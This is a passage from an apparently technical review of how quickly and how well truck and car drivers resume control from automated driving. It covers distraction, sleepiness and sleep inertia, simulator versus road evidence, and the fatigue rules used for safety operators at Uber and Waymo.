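Holding a device affects takeover much more than reading or watching something on it. The truck results show the same pattern, but the difference between the handheld and the mounted tablet was about twice as large as the car studies would suggest. Zhang recommends that drivers hold nothing if they may have to take over within about 7 seconds, and use a device mounted near the steering wheel instead.

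A few other effects look large but rest on five studies or fewer. Drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster when they could hear or feel the request than when they could only see it. A driver with closed eyes will miss any visual signal. Drivers who could anticipate the request were about half a second faster, and traffic slowed takeovers by about half a second.

The meta-analysis also found that takeover times tended to be more spread out in conditions with a longer average (correlation 0.82). A task that slows the typical driver is therefore likely to slow the slowest drivers even more. The truck drivers with closed eyes were an exception, so developers still need to measure the spread directly.

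Liang and colleagues favour a time budget that adapts to the driver's predicted takeover time. They consider physical readiness and visual attention the best-established inputs for this prediction. If a camera detected a tablet in the driver's hands, the truck could, in principle, issue its takeover request earlier.

Zhang thinks precise tuning to each driver is unrealistic. She thinks takeover time depends mainly on what the driver is doing and on the traffic, and only slightly on age, sex and personality. The same person can be quick on one trip and slow on the next. Her volunteers put their shoes back on, stretched, and checked that the tablet was properly shut. One spent several seconds looking for his glasses.

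This objection seems strong for the slowest takeovers, which matter most. A camera can detect the tablet but not the glasses in the door pocket. Liang and colleagues would add a time buffer to allow for prediction errors, but several seconds of searching for the glasses could use up an ordinary buffer. Prediction might still be worthwhile if the truck uses it to prevent bad situations, for example by asking the driver to sit up before a difficult stretch of road.

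Some experimental evidence supports such an early prompt. In a car simulator study, Zhang and her colleagues used a monitoring request, which asks the driver to watch the road because the system is uncertain but leaves the system driving. Drivers became more ready, both mentally and physically, and performed well when a takeover request followed. The only hazard was a pedestrian crossing the road, and drivers received five monitoring requests in 15 minutes. The study doesn't show whether they would still look up after months of prompts that were usually not followed by a takeover request.

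### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

In the German experiment, drivers reacted fastest when the steering jerked. As Lotz and colleagues point out, they felt the truck move and probably corrected it by instinct. They had not understood the situation any sooner, so takeover time does not measure the quality of a takeover.

Urgency also makes average takeover times misleading. In the meta-analysis, the average was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones. Drivers with less time respond faster, but Zhang cites several car studies in which they also crashed more often, steered or braked more abruptly and were worse at spotting hazards. In one of these, by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers with a 7-second time budget made riskier evasive manoeuvres and checked their mirrors less than people who had been driving manually all along.

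Judging drivers by how quickly they use the pedals can also be misleading, because waiting is sometimes the careful choice. After leaving the platoon, the Dutch truck drivers waited between 5 and 8 seconds on average before touching the accelerator, while the car drivers waited little more than 1 second. A coasting truck loses speed slowly, so the truck drivers probably waited on purpose to let the gap ahead grow.

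Researchers don't agree on when a takeover ends. The international standard ISO 21959 measures takeover time up to the start of manual driving, which some researchers take to mean hands on the wheel or a button press. Others, including Liang and colleagues, measure up to a conscious steering or braking action, typically a turn of the wheel by more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10 per cent. Neither event proves that the driver knows what is happening. The driver who hit the braking truck, for example, had already pressed the button.

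Drivers can take much longer to understand the traffic around them than to move back to the controls. Zhang reports that Lu, Coster and De Winter (2017) showed people video clips of traffic and found that they could need up to 20 seconds to take in the situation well enough. A truck at 65 mph covers about 580 metres in that time. Watching clips differs from driving, and a driver who knows the road and has been glancing up may need less time. Still, the result suggests that a driver could be steering competently within the lane while unaware of a car beside the trailer.

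Takeover quality is harder to measure than takeover time, and there is no accepted standard. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, including steering movements, braking, heart rate and questionnaires. Some of these conflict. A driver who brakes hard may have more time before a collision with the vehicle ahead, which looks safe on one indicator, but frighten everyone in the vehicle. In a truck, hard braking can also shift the load and surprise the traffic behind. Liang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of measure, which seems sensible, but until researchers use the same ones, two studies can reach opposite conclusions about similar driving.

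### How long control takes to settle

The Dutch team followed its truck drivers after the takeover to see when their driving became steady. The drivers' position in the lane varied most in the first 10 seconds and then settled. Their speed became steady within about 20 seconds. The gap to the truck ahead was still growing after a minute, and in the first experiment it levelled off after about a minute and a half, at 2.7 seconds.

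Drivers take a long time to reach a normal gap partly because trucks in a platoon travel so close together. At 80 km/h, the gap has to grow from 18 metres to 60. Even an alert driver needs between 40 and 85 seconds to do this when travelling half a metre to a metre per second slower than the lead truck. An automated truck that already keeps a normal distance would not have this problem. Zhang suggests that the platooning system could widen the gap itself before asking the driver to take over.

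Some of the effect does seem to come from the driver. In the second experiment, drivers who had been watching the road or using the mounted tablet were still following more closely two minutes after the takeover than when they drove manually throughout. Those who had been watching the road tended to keep the shortest gaps. Zhang's explanation is that they had become used to seeing a trailer 18 metres ahead. Watching the road prepared these drivers to take over quickly, but it may also have distorted their sense of a safe distance.

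Car studies give longer recovery times for some measures. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the vehicle. Skottke and colleagues (2014) found that drivers followed other vehicles too closely for about 10 kilometres, or roughly six minutes, after leaving an automated convoy. Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018) and Miller and Boyle (2019) also found after-effects on where drivers looked. According to Zhang, who cites all four studies, these included less attention to the centre of the road, longer glances away from it and inadequate mirror checks.

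On a quiet simulated motorway, a rested truck driver may need nearly half a minute after the takeover request to regain basic control of speed and lane position. All but the slowest takeovers happen within 8.5 seconds, and the driving then takes up to 20 seconds to settle. At 80 km/h the truck covers more than 600 metres in this time. The braking tests showed that drivers can deal with many hazards before the driving has settled. But most of this period comes after the driver has taken over, which strengthens the case for keeping automatic emergency braking and lane warnings active.

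### Simulators against real vehicles

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. In a simulator, nobody can get hurt, the traffic is simple and the volunteers know that researchers are watching. Zhang notes that people in experiments may try to behave well, which would make takeovers look better than they are in everyday driving. But a volunteer who feels no danger may not hurry.

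The best comparison for truck drivers comes from Lotz and colleagues, who had earlier run a similar experiment in a moving simulator. Across 755 urgent takeovers in the simulator, drivers first reacted after an average of 1.35 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.49 seconds. On the track, the average was 1.09 seconds and the standard deviation was 0.42 seconds. The simulator seems to have been a reasonable guide to how quickly drivers first move their hands and feet, although reactions in it were about a quarter of a second slower.

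The researchers also estimated that 99.7 per cent of takeovers took less than 2.82 seconds in the simulator and less than 2.34 seconds on the track. They calculated these limits by adding three standard deviations to the mean, a method that gives the 99.7 per cent figure only if the times follow a symmetrical bell curve. Takeover times rarely do, so these figures are a poor basis for a safety limit.

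The track experiment cannot show whether simulators measure takeover quality accurately. The prototype could not locate itself precisely enough for the researchers to measure how well drivers held the lane. Safety rules also prevented them from putting obstacles in front of a truck travelling at 90 km/h, so drivers had nothing to avoid. Simulators can include obstacles, but these pose no real danger to the driver.

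Castritius and colleagues (2020) studied professional drivers on public roads before and after they had followed another truck in a platoon. Afterwards, the drivers wandered more within their lane, as in the simulator studies, but unlike in those studies, they did not follow more closely. According to Zhang, the researchers cautioned that real traffic might explain this difference, since other vehicles affect how much space a truck can keep.

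Liang and colleagues cite a larger, real-world collection of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The average takeover time was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the experimental literature. The drivers were probably trained testers who were watching the road. If so, the figure is better evidence of how quickly safety operators take over than of how quickly a fallback-ready user who has been reading would.

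### Rare requests, long habit and real danger

None of these experiments is large enough to give a reliable estimate of the share of poor takeovers for the reliability model. When none of 22 drivers crashes in a braking test, the true crash rate could still be as high as 13 per cent. When one of 22 crashes, as happened after drivers rested with their eyes closed, the rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 23 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one takeover in 1,000 ends in a crash, researchers would have to test about 3,000 drivers once each and see no crashes.

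FMCSA's planned simulator study would be larger than the two Dutch truck experiments and the German one combined, but if none of its roughly 50 Level 3 drivers crashed, the true crash rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. The study would still be useful because it would question drivers between scenarios to measure their understanding directly, which the Dutch and German teams did not do.

Repetition is a harder problem, because recruiting more drivers wouldn't solve it. The 20 drivers on the German track made 356 takeovers, or about 18 each in 45 minutes. In the invented example from the reliability model, a truck issues 100 requests per million miles, so a driver who covers 100,000 miles a year would receive ten, which the German drivers received in less than half an hour. Since a second takeover is typically a second faster than the first, averages over many repetitions probably understate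 how long a driver would take after a month without a request.

Researchers could reduce this bias by analysing only each person's first, unannounced takeover, but the participants would still have just heard an explanation of the system. In Zhang's experiments, the automation drove for between 4 and 15 minutes at a time, while a long-haul driver might sit behind it for hours every day. With experience, that driver could learn to keep the tablet in its mount and the seat upright, or could equally come to expect that they will never need to take over. Short experiments can't show which habit drivers will develop, and a driver's behaviour in the first week may not predict their behaviour in the second year.

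Simulator experiments also don't reproduce the fear a driver feels in a real emergency. On a motorway, a driver who looks up to find stopped traffic ahead may brake harder than any volunteer, or may freeze or swerve. A swerve that is harmless in a simulator can roll a loaded truck. Researchers cannot ethically create that situation with a person on board, so evidence about it has to come from records of vehicles in use.

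## Takeover experiments with tired and sleeping drivers

The volunteers in those experiments were mostly rested. A long-haul driver may get a takeover request at night, after a week of short sleep, and could be sleepy, worn down by monotony, or asleep. These conditions have different causes, and drivers may need far more warning in one than in another.

### Sleepiness, fatigue and sleep inertia

Sleepiness is the pressure to fall asleep. It grows with lost sleep and hours awake, and it is stronger at night, when the body clock prepares the body for rest. Coffee can reduce it for a while, but only sleep removes it.

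Fatigue, meaning exhaustion of mind or body, is broader than drowsiness, and Liang and colleagues point out that a driver can be fatigued without being drowsy. Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues distinguish active fatigue, the usual kind in manual driving, from passive fatigue, which comes from monotony and monitoring. They assume that passive fatigue will be the main kind at Level 3. A change of activity may relieve passive fatigue, but it does not make up for lost sleep.

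Sleep inertia is the grogginess and slow thinking that follow waking. It is worst at the moment of waking and then fades, whereas sleepiness tends to get worse the longer someone drives. A driver woken by a takeover request therefore has to take over when sleep inertia is worst.

Researchers usually combine several measures of tiredness and sleep. The most common reaction-time test is the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person presses a button whenever a signal appears, for 3 to 10 minutes. Researchers count very slow responses as lapses. The test is sensitive but takes far too long to use during a takeover.

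Researchers can watch a driver's eyelids during the drive. On one scale for trained observers, closures of up to half a second suggest slight tiredness, closures of one to two seconds suggest severe tiredness, and longer closures suggest that the driver is nodding off.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is the only one of these measures that shows how deeply someone is sleeping. Specialists assign each 30 seconds of the recording to a stage: N1 (light sleep), N2 (stable sleep), N3 (deep sleep) or REM (sleep with vivid dreams). Slow delta waves dominate deep sleep, and fast beta waves accompany alertness and effort.

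The simplest way to measure sleepiness is to ask drivers to rate their own, for example on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and struggling to stay awake). Truck drivers' answers may be misleading. *Are professional drivers less sleepy than non-professional drivers?* (2018) used a simulator to compare young men who drive heavy vehicles for a living with young men who don't, by day and by night. The professionals reported less sleepiness, but they seemed to be underestimating it.

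### How soon drowsiness sets in

Experiments with truck drivers are scarce and mostly concern platoons. In *Driver behaviour and driver experience of partial and fully automated truck platooning*, Hjälmdahl, Krupenia and Thorslund (2017) studied the sleepiness of 24 male drivers in a truck simulator under partial and full automation. Some evidence suggests that platooning makes truck drivers feel sleepier, but it comes from self-ratings.

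The clearest figures on timing come from car drivers. *Tiredness and level 3*, from UDV, the accident research unit of the German insurers' association, describes an experiment with 60 people in a fixed-base simulator. Half had slept about five hours the night before and drove in simulated darkness between 8 p.m. and midnight. The other half had slept normally and drove by day. In each half, 15 people drove manually and 15 used a Level 3 system. They had no phones and nobody to talk to. Observers watched each driver's face through an infrared camera and rated tiredness every five minutes.

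| Group | Time until half the drivers were moderately tired |
|---|---|
| Automated driving, short of sleep | About 20 minutes |
| Automated driving, normal sleep | About 35 minutes |
| Manual driving, short of sleep | About 40 minutes |
| Manual driving, normal sleep | Not reached in about an hour |

Rested people using automation therefore became tired about as soon as sleep-deprived people who steered themselves. Some of the people using automation closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep.

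The observers also triggered the takeover requests, so they must have known which group each driver was in, and this may have influenced their ratings. The design also combined lost sleep with a late hour and darkness, so their effects can't be separated. The difference between automated and manual driving is easier to interpret, because the two groups in each half drove at the same times of day. It also appears outside simulators, on a test track where people were sleepier at Level 3 than at Level 2 or when driving themselves.

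The rested drivers' tiredness could be passive fatigue or sleepiness they already had. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* supports the second explanation. Its participants, who kept to their usual sleep schedules, felt sleepier, fell asleep involuntarily more often and reacted more slowly when supervising a self-driving vehicle than when driving manually. Steering may keep a mildly sleep-deprived person awake. If so, a driver who copes well with manual night driving could still fall asleep soon after automation takes over the steering.

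### How tired drivers take over

In the German experiment, the takeover request came as heavy rain began. Five seconds later, the car ahead braked from 120 to 80 km/h. Ninety per cent of the drivers using automation looked at the road within about a second. They had their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals after 3 to 4 seconds, and switched off the automation after 6 to 7 seconds.

Drivers taking over from automation took longer to work out what was going on. They needed 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and the speedometer, up to 6 seconds longer than drivers who had been in control throughout. Even so, they dealt with the braking car about as well as the manual drivers. UDV concludes that 12 to 15 seconds is enough warning for most drivers who are tired or have been using automation for more than half an hour.

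That conclusion applies only to moderate tiredness. For drivers who were short of sleep, the observers triggered the takeover request as soon as they saw moderate signs, such as eyelid closures approaching a second, so nobody in that group could become extremely tired first. *Asleep at the automated wheel* (Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, 2019) is a later, peer-reviewed account of the same experiment, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

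UDV also says that a Level 3 drive should last no more than 15 minutes if the driver has nothing else to do, but this limit is harder to justify. Tiredness ratings rose significantly between the 10th and 15th minutes, but drivers still managed to take over after as much as an hour. The limit makes more sense for someone who has to monitor the system, which a fallback-ready user does not. It would interrupt the automation at least 11 times on a three-hour motorway trip.

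### Whether a secondary task helps

UDV proposes instead giving the driver a task that the vehicle controls, presumably so that the vehicle can interrupt it when a takeover is needed. This is a reasonable idea for passive fatigue, but the experiment didn't test it, because none of its drivers had a secondary task.

In a comparison with UDV's earlier study, tired drivers with nothing to do responded about as slowly as alert drivers absorbed in a demanding task, apart from their first glance at the road. An absorbing task could therefore keep a driver awake without making the takeover any faster. It would still be worthwhile if the driver would otherwise fall asleep.

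Zhang's meta-analysis found that holding a device slows takeover much more than a hands-free task does, so a quiz on a mounted screen or a conversation would be better than a game on a phone. But no task replaces lost sleep, and a quiz that works for the first half hour may bore the driver by the third. The evidence here doesn't show how long the benefit would last on a night shift.

### Woken in a reclined seat

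If the driver falls asleep, the system has to wake them before they can take over. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) tested this in a car simulator with 24 volunteers aged 22 to 66 from a research institute's panel. They slept about four hours on average the night before each session, drove between 6 p.m. and midnight, and had no caffeine for at least four hours beforehand.

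When a participant switched on the automation, the backrest reclined to 45 degrees. After 20, 40 or 60 minutes, it rose again and the takeover request began. A voice told the driver to take over promptly because the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five. If the driver did not press a button on the steering wheel before the 30 seconds ran out, the vehicle stopped. The road was straight and free of traffic. Afterwards, the participants drove manually through a town for 5 to 10 minutes.

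Each person had three chances to sleep, making 72 drives in all. When the request came, people were in stable sleep in 34 drives, light sleep in 10, deep sleep in 3 and REM sleep in none. They were already awake in another 20, and noise in the recording hid the sleep stage in the remaining 5.

The average takeover time was 16.4 seconds (standard deviation 6.4 seconds). A truck at 65 mph would cover about 480 metres in that time. If the times follow the lognormal curve used earlier, about 4 per cent of takeovers would last longer than 30 seconds. The average includes drives in which the person was already awake, so it isn't an estimate for sleeping drivers alone.

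*Strategic naps in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) uses the same experiment to compare sleep stages. People woken from light sleep took significantly longer to take over than those already awake. People woken from stable or deep sleep were not significantly slower, but they made more driving errors afterwards. Measuring only takeover time would therefore make light sleep look more dangerous than deep sleep.

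They also tested a rule from aviation, the NASA nap, which limits pilots' naps in flight to 40 minutes so that they don't reach deep sleep. Drivers took over more slowly after longer naps, but sleep stages, not nap length, predicted their sleepiness and driving errors. A timer is therefore a poor safeguard. Deep sleep typically begins about 30 minutes after someone falls asleep, but it can begin earlier in people who are short of sleep, as many truck drivers are.

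### The arousal paradox

In this research, arousal means how activated a person is, from deep sleep to excitement or panic. Some theories treat it as a single state of the whole body. If they are right, brain activity, heart rate and how alert the person feels should all rise and fall together.

Drivers woken from stable or deep sleep had nearly twice as much slow delta brain activity during the takeover as those who had already been awake, and they rated themselves sleepier. Yet in the first 30 seconds of manual driving, their heart rate averaged 104 beats a minute, compared with 91 for those already awake, and their fast beta activity was also higher. People with more delta activity also tended to have faster heart rates. Tomzig and colleagues call this combination of a sleepy brain and an activated body the arousal paradox.

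The researchers suspect that the heart races from stress, because the driver feels slow but has only 30 seconds after the alarm to take charge of a moving vehicle. Stress would also explain why people woken from stable or deep sleep took over fairly quickly and then drove badly, since they would have been hurrying. This is only a hypothesis, because nobody in the experiment woke up without having to drive, so the researchers could not separate the effects of stress from those of sleep inertia. Body movements may also have distorted the EEG during the takeover.

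Between 30 and 60 seconds after the takeover, the differences in brain activity and heart rate were no longer significant. But driving errors built up over several minutes, so a normal-looking EEG doesn't prove that a person is driving normally. The comparison group was also tired, since they were tested in the evening after little sleep, so the gap between drivers who had just woken and properly rested drivers would probably be larger.

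Only three awakenings came from deep sleep, so the researchers had to combine them with the 34 from stable sleep. The paradox is therefore mainly a finding about stable sleep. The researchers recommend not waking people abruptly from either stage, or otherwise giving them enough time for arousal to return to normal before they take over.

### How the deadline changes the result

Earlier experiments by overlapping teams used different deadlines. In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) tested 31 car drivers when alert and after waking from stable sleep confirmed by EEG. *Duration of sleep inertia*, a review by Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues (2023) for the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes the procedure. The drivers had slept no more than about four hours the night before, fell asleep in the simulator in the early morning and were woken by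 a takeover request after 15 to 20 minutes of sleep. They had 15 seconds to take over. All of them did so, but they made more errors than when alert.

Other studies let people take over in their own time after a nap, with no deadline. One was *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025). Another, *Are Drivers Allowed to Sleep?* (2023), compared naps of 10 to 20 minutes with naps of 30 to 60 minutes.

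| Time allowed | Source | People | Takeover after sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | Wörle and colleagues | 31 | All in time |
| 30 s | Tomzig and colleagues | 24 | 16.4 s on average, including drivers already awake |
| 60 s | Earlier Wörle experiment, described by Fischer and colleagues | Not given in the review | All in time, 3 s slower than when awake |
| No limit | Diederichs and colleagues | 9 | 1.5 min on average, about 3.5 min at most |
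| No limit | *Are Drivers Allowed to Sleep?* | 13 | Roughly 3 to 4 min |

Most people can evidently press a button within 15 seconds of waking if they have to, but they take minutes when they can take their own time. *Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020) explains that the driver has to adjust the seat, regain control and recover from sleep, which takes longer than the few seconds that distracted drivers need.

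In the experiment with the 15-second deadline, drivers kept their lane very badly for the first three minutes after taking over, and drove more slowly and less steadily than usual for at least ten minutes. According to Fischer and colleagues, the deviations in lane position reached 0.25 metres, compared with 0.05 metres for drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent in the same simulator. The same deviation would matter more in a truck than in a car, because a truck 2.6 metres wide has only about half a metre to spare on each side in a standard American lane.

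People's own sense of when they are ready to drive may not be reliable either. The nine people who chose their own moment took over after 1.5 minutes on average, well before lane keeping recovered in the other experiment. The comparison is rough because the conditions differed, and daytime naps without prior sleep loss seem to leave only mild, short-lived impairment.

These experiments suggest that sleep leads to more poor takeovers, which a safe stop can't prevent. The evidence that it leads to more unanswered requests is weaker. But the experiments don't show that unanswered requests are rare, because even when all 31 people respond in time, the true failure rate could be as high as 9 per cent.

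### How long sleep inertia lasts

Fischer and colleagues reviewed 70 studies of sleep inertia because the aviation agency wanted to know whether it could assume an average duration of 30 minutes. Most results were consistent with that assumption. After night-time naps and awakenings, 12 of 16 studies reported that inertia lasted between 2.5 and 30 minutes. After daytime naps, it lasted from 0 to 35 minutes.

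These durations are imprecise. Most researchers considered sleep inertia over once performance no longer differed significantly from a baseline, but in a small group this can happen while some members are still struggling. Some researchers tested people only every 15 or 30 minutes, and almost all the work took place in laboratories.

The most worrying result for truck drivers comes from an experiment by McHill and colleagues (2019), which the review describes. People who had eight hours in every 24 to sleep recovered from sleep inertia within 20 minutes. In people limited to 5.6 hours under the same research design, it lasted more than 70 minutes. It was also worse when they woke during their biological night. A driver near the end of a week of night work could be short of sleep and also wake during the biological night.

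People can be severely impaired just after waking. Bruck and Pisani (1999) woke people at night to direct a simulated response to a forest fire. In the first three minutes, their decision-making was about 50 per cent below its best, but they had recovered most of the loss after 20 minutes. In an experiment by Wertz and colleagues (2006), people did arithmetic worse just after waking from a full night's sleep than after staying awake for 26 hours.

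Well-practised skills may suffer less than judgement. Horne and Moseley (2011) gave junior officers in the military reserve a tactical problem six minutes after waking them at about 3 a.m. Their trained planning skills held up, but eight out of ten failed the task, compared with three out of ten in a group who had slept properly and been up for an hour. Four of those woken at night could not cope when the situation suddenly changed. The early hour and short sleep contributed to the result, along with sleep inertia. Still, a truck driver might steer adequately from habit but misjudge why the system had issued a takeover request.

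In 2011, a first officer on an Air Canada flight acted less than a minute after waking from a nap, and seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed. According to Tomzig and colleagues, investigators identified sleep inertia as the main cause. Under aviation guidelines, pilots should wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. The Sleep Research Society's *Fighting grogginess after sleep* (2023) likewise advises waiting at least 20 minutes before driving a car.

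Countermeasures can help drivers recover faster after waking, but mostly not fast enough for an emergency. Caffeine worked in all five studies that Fischer and colleagues found, but when military personnel chewed caffeine gum on waking, it took 6 to 12 minutes to help. In another experiment, drinking coffee just before a 30-minute nap prevented impairment after waking, perhaps partly because people slept about ten minutes less. Bright light and loud noise also look promising. Exercise made people feel less sleepy without improving their performance, which could encourage a driver to take over too soon.

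### How much warning each driver needs

| State when the request comes | Warning the evidence supports | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Awake but tired from monotony | 12 to 15 seconds for most drivers | 30 car drivers using automation, none of them extremely sleep-deprived |
| Dozing or in light sleep | At least 30 seconds, provisionally | 10 awakenings from light sleep |
| In stable sleep | At least 10 minutes between waking and driving | Lane keeping and speed after short naps in a car simulator |
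| In deep sleep | No figure from driving experiments | 3 awakenings |

The first figure leaves out the slowest drivers, so it is a minimum for design and not a safe limit. The slowest of the Dutch truck drivers who had rested with their eyes closed took 13 seconds just to press the button.

For light sleep, 30 seconds allows for the slow takeovers that Tomzig and colleagues observed, plus a little time to look around. Ten awakenings are too few to estimate how often a driver would miss the deadline. A camera may also be unable to tell a dozing driver from one in stable sleep, in which case the longer figure would be safer.

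The figure for stable sleep is a lower bound, because drivers were still not holding a steady speed when the ten-minute measurement ended. A truck at 65 mph covers about 17 kilometres in that time, so drivers can get that much warning only for a planned handover. If a sensor broke while the driver was asleep, the truck would have to stop or keep driving safely by itself.

The general advice to wait 20 minutes after waking from deep sleep is a sensible starting point, but the experiment with restricted sleep suggests that even an hour may be too short for someone with a large sleep debt. A takeover time measured in seconds can't be justified for a driver in deep sleep, so a developer who allows deep sleep can't count on the driver as the fallback for a sudden fault.

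Most of these figures come from simulator experiments with car drivers who had had one bad night. In the 2025 experiment, the drivers slept in the simulator for only about two-thirds of the time available. A truck driver working a fifth consecutive night may fall asleep faster, sleep more deeply in a familiar cab and take longer to recover. A driver in a bunk behind the seats would also need time to climb out and reach the wheel. UDV acknowledges that its experiment did not reproduce the accumulated sleep loss of groups such as truck drivers.

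## How people supervise automation on real roads, and how well cameras detect inattention

Simulator volunteers take part for a day or an evening, while drivers on real roads supervise automation for weeks or years, usually with no researcher beside them, and may stop paying attention once they are used to it. The records from real roads mainly cover car drivers using driver assistance and safety operators in test vehicles. Both groups must watch the road throughout, so their lapses don't predict how a fallback-ready user would respond to a takeover request, but they do show how well people keep up a monitoring task they have agreed to do.

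### Car drivers in everyday traffic

A naturalistic study uses cameras and sensors to record people on their ordinary journeys. Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) lent ten cars to 120 people from the Washington, DC, area for an NHTSA study, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*. Each person drove one car for four weeks. The cars, made by Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo, could steer and control their speed at the same time. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, including 70,384 at 40 mph or more with both features on.

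The researchers then examined short samples of video to see what drivers were doing.

| | No features on | One feature on | Both features on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in which the driver was only driving | 34.0% | 38.0% | 40.1% |
| Time with eyes off the road during another task | 11.7% | 11.2% | 13.2% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. In most samples, drivers were doing something besides driving, whether or not the car was steering. The most common activity was talking to a passenger. Long-haul truck drivers usually have no passenger, so their mix of distractions would be different.

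The cars sometimes prompted drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. The researchers sampled 449 of these prompts, and in 118 the driver had both hands off the wheel. Drivers reacted within five seconds in 95 of those 118 cases, after 0.94 seconds on average, and in 83 they put a hand back on the wheel. In the six slow or missing responses that the researchers describe in detail, attentive drivers were deliberately waiting to see what the car would do, often while explaining it to a passenger.

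The study recorded 66 near-crashes and five minor crashes, and found no link between their frequency and the use of the features. Both features were on shortly before one crash, in which the driver tried to enter a buses-only toll lane and hit the gate at low speed. The driver had overridden the automation by braking before the impact.

These results are reassuring, but they don't establish that the features are safe. Even with no injuries in 70,384 miles, the true rate of injury crashes could still be as high as one in every 23,500 miles. Drivers also chose when to use the features. The odds that the features were on were about half as high in rain as in clear weather, and about twice as high on controlled-access interstates as on roads through business or industrial areas. A simple comparison of crash rates with the features on and off would therefore partly reflect differences in weather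 and road type.

The results also come from cars. The closest truck study that Russell and colleagues cite, by Grove and colleagues (2016), examined collision avoidance systems, which warn the driver and brake but do not steer, so the driver still has plenty to do.

### Whether attention fades with use

Over the four weeks, drivers did not become slower to react to the prompts. They put their hands back on the wheel slightly faster in later weeks, but this trend disappeared when the researchers removed four first-week cases in which drivers were testing the car. Drivers also did not become more likely to do other things when the features were on. Their trust in the speed control grew, apparently because they had learned its limits, while their trust in the steering hardly changed.

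Some evidence suggests that supervising automation takes more effort than driving. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), an American research charity, measured drivers' mental workload with a detection response task, in which people respond to a repeated signal while driving. Workload rose under Level 2 automation, and the foundation suggests that drivers may have paid more attention to their surroundings than when driving manually. But this was an experiment, and people may work harder at supervising when researchers are testing them.

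The most discouraging account comes from Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In 2012 and 2013, employees who had not worked on the technology took the project's test cars onto freeways. The system drove within its lane, and the employees had to watch it throughout. According to Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, the employees had two hours of training and knew cameras were recording them. Even so, some used phones and other devices extensively or took their hands off the wheel for long periods, and some fell asleep. Every participant was clearly inattentive at some point.

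Incautious behaviour was much more common in longer drives. It appeared in 11 per cent of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and 66 per cent of those longer than 30 minutes, and the pattern was evident within two weeks of use. Attention probably got worse during the drive. Longer sessions allow more time for a lapse, but if lapses came at a constant rate, the long sessions would have had to last about nine times as long as the short ones to produce this gap. However, Favaro and colleagues don't give the number of drivers or sessions, and Waymo has an interest in the conclusion because it uses this experience to explain why it chose to develop a Level 4 system.

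The results of the two programmes are hard to reconcile. One possible explanation is that people in ordinary cars use automation in short bursts. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* covers 47 vehicles and reports that the automation was on for an average of 7.2 minutes in trips of 22.8 minutes. The researchers saw signs of potential misuse but left measuring its frequency to future work. However, Russell and colleagues found that results for drives longer than two hours were similar to those of their main study, which counts against this explanation. The Google employees may instead have trusted their system more because it drove better.

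A three-hour motorway trip in a truck is closer to the Google case than to a seven-minute burst. To find out how drivers behave on such trips, researchers would need to record truck drivers before and after a fleet introduces the automation. *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (2022) recorded car drivers this way, with one month of unassisted driving and two months in which they could use automation as they wished.

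### How developers manage safety operators

Safety operators are trained, and their contracts require them to watch the road. Developers can also limit operators' hours, put a second person in the vehicle or monitor operators by camera. After a test car from Uber's former self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the division's rules in its crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

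| | Before the crash | When testing resumed in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the driver's seat | 10 hours at most | 4 hours per shift at most |
| Breaks | Required after 4.5 hours, recommended after 2.5 | Required after 2 hours |
| People in the car | One, since autumn 2017 | Two |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of video | Camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |

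Even before the crash, Uber's operators trained for at least three weeks. They practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and learned to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Originally, one person watched the road while another recorded the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber later introduced a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to put more test vehicles on the road.

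Waymo, by contrast, does not treat a second person as enough protection. Favaro and colleagues point out that someone in the passenger seat can't see the driver's face properly and may be busy with other work. Operators told the company that they took pride in not looking tired and were reluctant to report a colleague they liked. Some timed their breaks to suit their partner. Others relied on their partner to notice their tiredness and monitored it less themselves. Waymo's framework pairs new operators at first, then allows them to work alone with certain software versions once they have passed an assessment.

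The framework combines 20 measures against fatigue. Operators regularly rate their own sleepiness on the Karolinska scale and should consider a break if they reach 6 out of 9. When shifts have to change, they should move later rather than earlier. If an operator hasn't interacted with the car for a while, it may ask a question about driving conditions, which they answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel. If they don't respond, they may get another question and then a call from support staff. Such tasks improve alertness only briefly, so the car has to repeat them.

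The framework also adds a second alert if the operator doesn't seem to have taken control after a handover. For example, an operator who knocks the accelerator after hitting a pothole can switch the automation off without noticing.

These are recommendations, and Waymo has not shown how much each one reduces fatigue. The framework does not cover Waymo's trucks, although Waymo says its truck testing adopts many of the same practices. Drivers of test trucks must also comply with the federal hours-of-service rules.

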